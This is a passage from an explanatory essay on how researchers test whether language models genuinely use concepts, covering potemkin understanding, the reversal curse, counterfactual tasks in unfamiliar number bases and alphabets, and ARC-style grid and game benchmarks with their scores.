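Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn more complex structures. Such failures are hard to interpret because the model may be unable to represent the rule, or it may have learned the separate facts without combining them. Similarly, a traveller may know how far a town is from three others without having worked out where it is.

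## Testing whether a model uses the concepts it can define

A model may also be able to define a concept without being able to apply it. A language model asked what a haiku is will probably answer that it is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Many web pages and schoolbooks give this definition in nearly the same words, so the model may have memorized it. It could then repeat the definition without being able to count syllables or tell a haiku from another short poem.

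A correct definition is weak evidence that a model has a concept, but it is a good starting point for a test. If the model defines a term correctly and then mishandles instances of it, unfamiliarity with the word can't explain the failure.

### From a definition to its use

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use concepts they define correctly. They asked a model to define a concept and counted its answers on three other tasks only if the definition was correct. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

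Researchers have used the term "potemkin" for a model's failure to apply a concept it has correctly defined. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with nothing behind them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and recognised that they did not when the researchers asked.

The test covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists judged which biases each post showed.

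The seven models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

### How the rate is calculated

The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for these questions, which gives a guessing model a rate of 1.

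Suppose a model defines eight out of ten concepts correctly and then answers ten classification questions about each concept. Only the 80 questions about the eight concepts count. If it gets 20 of them wrong, its rate is

2 × 20/80 = 0.5.

Suppose the model also tries to write one instance of each of the eight concepts and fails twice. Its generation rate, which is not doubled, is 2/8 = 0.25. The model was wrong a quarter of the time in both tasks, but its classification rate is twice its generation rate.

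Mancoridis and colleagues report overall rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is doubled, so 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The table shows how often the models were wrong in each domain, without the doubling, as a simple average over the seven models. The last row comes from the published overall rates.

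| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that the doubling seemed to inflate the numbers, and halved all of them. But the researchers had doubled only the classification rates. Claude's generation rate of 0.22 in game theory, for instance, is two failures in nine attempts, with no doubling. The post's figure of 20% for generation and editing is therefore half the true one.

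The rates also depend on how hard the tasks were. In game theory, Gemini and Qwen2-VL generated no correct examples of the nine concepts. One task required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no repeated numbers. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake with the eighteen different payoffs. Each model made only one attempt per concept, so one mistake changed its rate by 11 percentage points.

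The models had the opposite difficulty with biases. They were good at writing a story that illustrated two biases while avoiding a third, but their judgements about the Reddit posts often differed from the psychologists'. The psychologists worked from a definition of each bias, and the researchers treated the majority view of three psychologists as the correct answer, so some of the models' errors may be debatable judgements about unclear cases.

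Millière and Buckner warn that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a failure may not show a lack of competence. Rhyme is a likely example, because it depends on how words sound and a language model receives tokens that may not reflect those sounds. A model that writes a bad rhyme may have a concept of rhyme but lack information about pronunciation, as a person might when writing in a foreign language.

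### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that models sometimes misuse concepts, and that no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers. They argue that exams designed for people are therefore unreliable tests of models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

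if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A model may interpret the concept in a way that no person would, and then its correct answers to the keystone questions don't guarantee that its other answers are right.

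The reasoning is valid, but the experiment also assumes that a definition is a keystone, meaning that a person who can state it correctly understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this assumption by giving people the questions. They offer examples of mistakes that people would not make, but they selected these examples themselves. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them.

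The assumption that someone who can define a concept can also use it is plausible for a haiku, since anyone who can state the rule can probably check a poem by counting on their fingers. It is much less plausible for a Shakespearean sonnet, because most people who can define one would struggle to write in iambic pentameter. A student can also define a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random with certain probabilities, but be unable to construct a game where one of those probabilities is 0.3.

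Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may not be enough to show understanding, since we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before deciding that the student understands it. So they also measured how often a model answered ten more questions correctly after it had both given a good definition and classified some examples correctly. Models did only modestly better under this stricter requirement. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, which a model with 90% accuracy would meet only about 35% of the time.

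The study has no results from people, so it cannot show that the models' mistakes are inhuman, although even the LessWrong post says people would probably fail less often. The comparison with people matters less for deciding whether a model has a concept. If a student can recite the definition of an anapest but never find one in a line of verse, we conclude that the student has only memorised the words, and we can conclude the same about a model.

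But these models did more than recite definitions, since they classified about 72% of the examples correctly, well above chance. Either a set of heuristics or a sound concept that the models often failed to apply could produce this result.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Another of the study's measures needs no human labels. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the model whether each item it had given was an instance of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted its first answer about 32% of the time. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason step by step, did so no more than 2% of the time.

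A model can be consistent and still misuse a concept, because a stable misunderstanding would produce consistent errors. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 but did worse at editing, with a rate of 0.52 against 0.36, where higher is worse. Still, GPT-4o's contradictions are hard to explain if a single representation guides both how it writes examples and how it judges them.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Overall, the models' grades disagreed with their answers about 31% of the time, a rate of 0.62 on the researchers' measure. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its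 own wrong answers. That claim is too strong, since a person who understands cousins can also miscount generations when checking an answer.

These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models. The closest later evidence concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. A model might correctly say that Ana does not know the milk is sour, but then predict that she will pour it away without tasting it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a pronounced gap of this kind on one benchmark, though its size varied with the model and the task.

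Help in the prompt and further training each narrowed the gap. The effect of the help is more informative, because further training may teach a model something it did not know. If a hint is enough to make a model use what it has just said, some of its failures come from not using knowledge it has.

In a harder test, models must find fault with definitions. The steps in *The Counterexample Game* (2026) include describing a realistic case that a definition gets wrong, then repairing the definition without merely listing exceptions. One starting definition of a friend is "a person you like who also likes you". Two colleagues who like each other but have hardly spoken would be a counterexample. A model cannot find such a case by repeating the definition, but it may remember counterexamples to definitions that philosophers have discussed for decades.

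### Physical concepts in words and on a grid

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) compares models' descriptions of physical concepts with their ability to recognise the same concepts in drawings. Its test, PhysiCo, covers 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light.

In the verbal part, models read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name and other revealing words hidden, and chose the concept from four options. GPT-3.5 was right 97.3% of the time and GPT-4 95.0%. The models also wrote their own descriptions of the concepts, and human judges found no factual errors in the ones GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

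In the other part, each question showed three pairs of grids of coloured squares. The second grid in each pair showed how the first had changed. For gravity, the grids might show an apple falling from a tree or an object following a curved path through the air. Models again chose from four concepts, and received the grids either as pictures or as rows of numbers that stood for colours.

Annotators drew the core questions for the test. For the associative questions, they chose puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) that reminded them of a physical concept. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of grids. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

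| | Form of the grids | Core test | Associative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Numbers | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | Numbers | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | Pictures | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o3-mini | Numbers | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Numbers | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| People | | 89.5 | 77.8 |

The paper concludes that the models are stochastic parrots to some degree, because they can describe gravity but cannot recognise it in a drawing. The results show that a good definition is little evidence that a model can use the concept. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem equally competent when they describe concepts in words, but GPT-3.5 scored close to chance on the grids.

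But the two parts of PhysiCo differ in more than one way. The verbal questions use text that was probably in the models' training data, while the grids are new and require a model to recognize what is happening in an unfamiliar format. A person who could not make out the drawings would also fail the grid questions, however well they understood gravity.

### Whether the format is the difficulty

The researchers tested this explanation by asking GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed. It got 86.7% of the pairs completely right. Having it describe the grids before choosing a concept did not improve its score. If the model could describe the falling object but not identify gravity, something other than the format would be causing the failure.

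At 86.7% accuracy per pair, GPT-4o would read all three pairs in a question correctly only about 65% of the time, if errors are independent. It could often answer without reading every pair correctly, so mistakes in perception probably explain some of its failures but not most of them.

Practice with grids did not help either. GPT-4 did slightly worse on one set of core questions after seeing three solved examples about other concepts, and much worse after nine. The researchers also trained two small models, Mistral and Llama-3, on many other grids, but their scores stayed near chance. Those scores are weak evidence about stronger models, since a small model may learn to read the format and still be unable to do the task.

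Even with practice on grids, a solver would still have to guess what the artist wanted to illustrate to answer "gravity", because a square that moves down the page has no visible mass and nothing in the picture indicates a force. People who have seen many textbook diagrams know the conventions for such drawings, so their high scores reflect that experience as well as their knowledge of physics.

Models have since become much better at grid puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests 16 concepts, such as "above and below" and "center". Qwen3-32B scored 10.50%, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B scored more than 60% on average, despite having fewer parameters. Scores were high for spatial concepts and lower for counting and comparing objects. PhysiCo's results therefore should not be generalized to current models, though better grid scores do not show that models understand physics better.

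Each task in this newer test has ten questions that depend on one rule, and the models often answered some correctly and others incorrectly. That resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it, because a model that has found the rule should be able to apply it again. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) shows how to study such cases by scoring the grid a model produces separately from the rule it states. A correct rule with a wrong grid suggests that the model misapplied the rule, while a correct grid with an unintended rule suggests that it used a shortcut.

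A model may also be familiar with grids without being able to keep track of their contents. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did better on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of ARC puzzles, than their ability to count would predict, but they failed one of the probe's tasks with only four objects. The paper suggests that these models know the puzzle format well but are less good at modelling a task, though it did not test this by changing the format.

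### The same content in different words and languages

Paraphrasing a question changes it much less than converting it from words to grids, and is a more direct test of Cassirer's idea that a symbol, unlike a signal, can vary in form. If a model knows that "Ana owes Ben £20" and "Ben is £20 short until Ana pays him back" describe the same debt, it should draw the same conclusions from both.

The new wording must not change the question. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which repeats psychology experiments with language models in place of people, uses paraphrases that keep every entity, quantity and answer option. If a model's results depended on recognising the original wording, paraphrasing should make them much worse. The study also asked models to identify the experiments. In the Trust Game, a well-known experiment about sharing money, two models usually identified the experiment but did not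 behave as its human participants had, so recognising a test does not ensure that a model can do what it requires.

In the reverse dictionary experiments by Xu and colleagues, rewriting the descriptions made LLaMA3-70B only a little less accurate. A model can depend more on a fact's wording when it has learned the fact through further training, known as fine-tuning, than when the fact is in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put documents full of invented facts in the prompts of some Gemini 1.5 Flash models and fine-tuned others on the documents. When the researchers rephrased the facts, the models with the documents in their prompts did somewhat better than the fine-tuned ones.

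Asking the same question in a second language changes the wording completely, so agreement between the answers is strong evidence against surface generalisation. Disagreement is harder to interpret. If a model correctly says in English that a forgiven debt needs no repayment, but gives the wrong answer in Finnish, its concept may be tied to English or its Finnish may be poor. An experimenter can reduce this doubt by first asking the model to translate each question and counting only those it translates correctly, much as Mancoridis and colleagues counted only concepts the model could define.

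The model could also give consistent answers because it learned about debts separately in English and Finnish, since people discuss them in both languages. A better test would be to teach the model a concept or fact only in English, then ask about it in Finnish. Even then, its answers alone would not reveal whether the two languages share an internal representation or whether the model translates the Finnish question into English before answering.

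### Facts learned in one direction

A statement can also be reversed without changing its meaning. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often learned such facts in only one direction.

Researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and for others it came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then asked the model new questions, some giving the name and asking for the description, and others giving the description and asking for the name.

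| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more important because they show that the model had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. When the question gave a description that had followed a name in training, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and training on other facts in both orders did not help.

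The 30 wordings made no difference to the reversed questions because every wording kept the original order. A model that passes a paraphrase test may therefore still fail when the order changes, so a tester needs to vary both the wording and the order.

Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the company may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Llama models without such training had a similar weakness.

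This seems to fit the stored-pairs explanation, with "Tom Cruise's mother" as the input and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as the response. Sentences that repeat the fact in the same order would strengthen that link without creating one in the other direction. People have a milder version of this. Someone who learns French vocabulary by translating into English may hesitate when asked for the French word, but will usually recognise it.

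### Where the direction comes from

A model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Given "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", it can name the film's director. Berglund and colleagues noted this, and Lampinen and colleagues tested it more thoroughly. When the prompt contained all the training sentences about the invented celebrities, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero. The fine-tuned model always favored names it had learned to produce as answers, regardless of the question.

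The fixed direction seems to arise when training stores a fact in the weights, not when the model reasons about a relation. In next-token prediction, a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name and then gives her film's title trains the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title.

A different training task can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. On the same reversal test, GLM got about 80% right and Llama 0%. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

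Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute it to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in an enormous collection of text. To fix this, they train the model on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

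Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write down reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did about as well on reversed questions about the celebrities as the model with the facts in its prompt. The model wrote the reversed facts itself, so it must already have been able to work them out.

The curse is also weaker for facts that belong to a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with invented words for everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on texts about this hierarchy produced some correct reversals, though fewer than putting the texts in the prompt. They suggest that related facts help the model reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact may help it connect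 eagles with birds. The facts about Daphne Barrington were isolated, so the model had no related facts to use.

Models also made mistakes when the facts were in the prompt. Putting facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a minimal advantage when the texts contained only one fact about a category. The researchers suspect that nonsense words interfere with reasoning over long prompts. A model's ability to use a relation may therefore depend partly on how familiar the related terms are.

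The reversal curse is poor evidence that a model lacks the concept of a mother. If a model reads that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother and then says that he is her son, it can use the relation in both directions. But someone with the concept can usually apply it to remembered facts as well as written ones, and the models in these experiments often could not. To find out why a model fails, a tester can ask a reversed question first without the fact in the prompt and then with it. A model that fails only the first time has trouble retrieving the fact, while a model that fails both times may not understand the relation.

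## Testing whether a model can follow a concept when the rules change

Rewording or reversing a statement doesn't change what is true, so a model that has stored the right answer may still produce it. A harder test keeps the concept but changes a rule that people usually take for granted, which makes the stored answer wrong. The question about debts that halve every year is an example. Cassirer regarded thinking about the merely possible as a mark of symbol use, and researchers can use these tests to score how well a model does it.

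Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called such tests counterfactual tasks. In slightly simplified notation, they treat a task as a function

*y* = *f*(*x*, *r*),

where *x* is the question, *r* the rules in force and *y* the correct answer. Most text about a task assumes the same usual rules, *r*₀. A model that has learned only which answer goes with each question under *r*₀ will give *f*(*x*, *r*₀) even when the prompt states other rules. A model that has learned *f* in general can take the new rules into account.

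The new rules only need to differ from the ones most text assumes. Training text may well contain some arithmetic in unusual bases, and Wu and colleagues did not try to rule this out.

### Addition in base nine

In base nine, the columns of a number stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones. There is no digit 9, and the number after 8 is written 10.

Take the sum 27 + 15. In base ten, seven and five make twelve, so one writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In base nine, seven and five still make twelve, but twelve is one nine and three ones, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 43. Converting the numbers confirms this:

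27₉ = 2 × 9 + 7 = 25
15₉ = 1 × 9 + 5 = 14
25 + 14 = 39 = 4 × 9 + 3 = 43₉

The procedure is the same in base nine as in base ten, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The four explanations of a model's success therefore lead to different answers.

| Explanation | Likely answer in base nine | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 42 | It recalls the usual answer to 27 + 15 |
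| Surface generalisation | 42 | The question looks like other two-digit sums |
| Bundle of heuristics | 46, or another near miss | One rule adds in base ten, and another rewrites forty-two in base nine |
| Reused representation | 43 | It carries at nine instead of ten |

A model that answers 46 correctly adds 27 and 15 in base ten to get 42, then correctly converts 42 to base nine. Its mistake is that it treats 27 and 15 as base-ten numbers when they were already in base nine.

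Experimenters have to choose the sums carefully, because some have the same answer in base nine and base ten. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both, because neither column reaches nine. About 24% of all sums of two two-digit numbers in base nine are like this, so a model that always added in base ten could get nearly a quarter of randomly chosen sums right.

A single answer of 43 is not conclusive, since a model might have seen that sum in a lesson on number bases. It could also convert both numbers to base ten, add them and convert the result back. That procedure differs from carrying at nine, but it would still require the model to understand what a base is.

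### GPT-4 under unfamiliar rules

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. They tested addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They also invented ThonPy, a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. The models had to judge whether opening chess moves were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. Other tasks included guitar chords on a retuned instrument and logical arguments whose premises contradicted common sense.

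A model might fail such a task simply because it misread the instructions. To check for this, the researchers added an easier question about the new rules. In base nine, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers 30 when given 28 has understood when to carry. In chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer. The better-than-chance performance is evidence that the models did more than recall stored pairs, though the drop suggests they were not using a fully general procedure.

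As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the drop supports their conclusion only if the two versions of a task are equally hard. In principle, addition is no harder in base nine than in base ten, but a person used to base ten will be slow in base nine and will sometimes carry at ten out of habit. Nobody would infer that this person has no concept of addition. The kind of mistake is therefore more informative than the size of the drop. A model that keeps giving the base-ten answer, 42, is ignoring the rule, while one that usually carries at nine but occasionally fails to carry is following it imperfectly.

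Researchers who train a model themselves can choose which cases it sees in training. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which every training sentence had the subject next to the verb. The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the subject from the verb. Making the verb agree with the nearest noun would have worked throughout training, so the models had learned something more general than their training required.

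### Letter strings in a reordered alphabet

A dispute about letter-string analogies raised the same problem. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved these analogies about as well as people did.

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They began each problem with a fictional alphabet, which started x y l k w b f z t n. In this alphabet, xylk changes to xylw, so bfzt should change to bfzn. A solver who answers bfzu has used the ordinary alphabet, in which u follows t. Some problems required moving more than one place along the alphabet. They also gave the problems to people, mainly to check that the problems were reasonable.

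Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT models and people on analogies using alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. The models could usually identify the letter before or after another in the new alphabet, so they could follow the instructions. They still did worse on the analogies than with the ordinary alphabet, while the changes made little difference to people's performance.

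In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. With a scrambled alphabet, a solver may have to find a letter in a list and count forward from it. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people when it could write and run a program to do the counting, but did as badly as the critics had found when it couldn't.

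This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy. A program can find the letter two places after t, but the model first has to work out that it needs that letter. Lewis and Mitchell's check does not refute the reply, because naming a letter's immediate neighbour takes less counting than moving several places.

The critics were still right that success with the ordinary alphabet was misleading. GPT-4 did not need to count there because it could rely on an order it had seen many times. People also rely on a memorised order, which is why reciting the alphabet backwards is hard, but Lewis and Mitchell's participants could do without it.

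### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The models in this dispute are several generations old, and much of the evidence about their successors comes from grid puzzles. In ARC, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from examples and then apply to a test grid. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, told the models the new rule.

Moskvichev and colleagues (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, worried that ARC might be too hard to be useful for research. They designed easier puzzles around 16 concepts, with 30 test grids each. One puzzle about "inside and outside" might require recolouring the lines inside a box, while another might require removing the coloured squares between two lines. A solver who has only learned to recolour things in boxes will fail the second puzzle.

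In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger and colleagues gave three reasoning models all 480 test grids. The models received each grid either as a picture or as rows of numbers that stood for colours. In some runs, they could also write and run Python programs. The table shows the percentage of grids the models got exactly right at medium reasoning effort.

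| | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

On these scores alone, o3 was slightly better than people at the puzzles, provided it received them as numbers.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The models also had to state the rule in words, and the researchers sorted these rules into three groups. Some used the concept the puzzle was about, others fitted the examples without using that concept, and the rest did not fit the examples.

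In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often and choose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer for the test grid. But the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule could fail if the same colours were numbered differently.

About 27% of the rules that o3 and Gemini stated with correct grids were unintended or did not fit the examples, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% of people's rules for correct grids. If all of those were unintended too, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference. People more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models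 more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

A model may not have used its stated rule to find the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid agreed with its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes the rules useful evidence, although a model could find the grid first and then devise a rule to fit it.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they received only numbers. Still, the study shows that a correct grid is weak evidence that a model used the concept the puzzle's designer intended.

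With pictures, the models had the opposite problem. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but got only 29.2% of all the grids right. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. This was partly because the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Performance can therefore understate a model's competence as well as overstate it.

When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times each, a model's rules for the same puzzle fell into the same group every time in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare. A model might reason about objects on one attempt and about code numbers on the next, so it would be wrong to say it has one fixed way of solving the puzzle.

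### Ten grids for the same rule

The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. *ConceptARC at Scale* uses a program to generate new puzzles from three kinds of component: a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, a grid might contain a hollow yellow rectangle and some red squares, with the rule that every square inside the rectangle turns green. If the rule applies to the squares above an object instead, the puzzle tests a different concept with the same action. Each puzzle has ten test grids because a rule that works on one may fail on another.

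The best of the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right, but no model got all ten grids right for more than 24% of the puzzles. Some inconsistency is unsurprising, since a model with an independent 63.48% chance of success on each grid would get all ten right for only 1% of the puzzles. The actual figure is much higher, so the model's correct answers were concentrated in certain puzzles.

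The results are close to what one would expect from a model that finds the rule for 70% of the puzzles and then applies it correctly nine times out of ten:

0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of grids
0.7 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 24% of puzzles with all ten grids right

A model could also produce the same two percentages if it often found a rule that works for most of the grids but not all of them. Its rule would be narrower than the intended one, whereas the first model would have the right rule and occasionally make mistakes in applying it.

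### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues report that the best entry in its 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. A preview version of o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different hidden set. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* on the news site The Decoder.

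ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, states that at least two people without special training solved each one. Scores have also risen quickly on this test. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. When the competition ended, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score among commercial models verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, at 37.6%. The Decoder reports 90.4% for Opus 5, and OpenAI itself reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

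In December 2026, researcher Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna won the first grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 91.25%. Their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (OTS, 2026), reports that the system used open-source AI without internet access and that four teams passed the 85% threshold. Competition entries run under strict limits on computing power, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of commercial models.

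These scores show that current systems can find and apply many rules they have not seen before. But they count only correct grids, so they do not show how often the systems relied on unintended features. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in which models seemed to depend on the usual code numbers for colours. Changing the code for green from 3 to 7 would not affect the answers of a solver that used only shapes and positions.

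### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple games instead of static puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, it is

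min(1, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. A model's total is therefore not the percentage of games it solved, and a model that finishes a game by trial and error may get almost nothing.

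According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The score difference persisted at several levels of reasoning effort.

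| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the other. One plausible reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the same things again, which extra effort helps it do. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly, even if they had understood the rules a moment before. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that Astra could not understand the games.

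OpenAI had already found the same effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but that Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness made for the test.

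An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why Chollet makes this distinction. With a harness that researchers had designed by hand, the model scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The researchers had supplied the strategy through the harness, and it did not work on the unfamiliar game.

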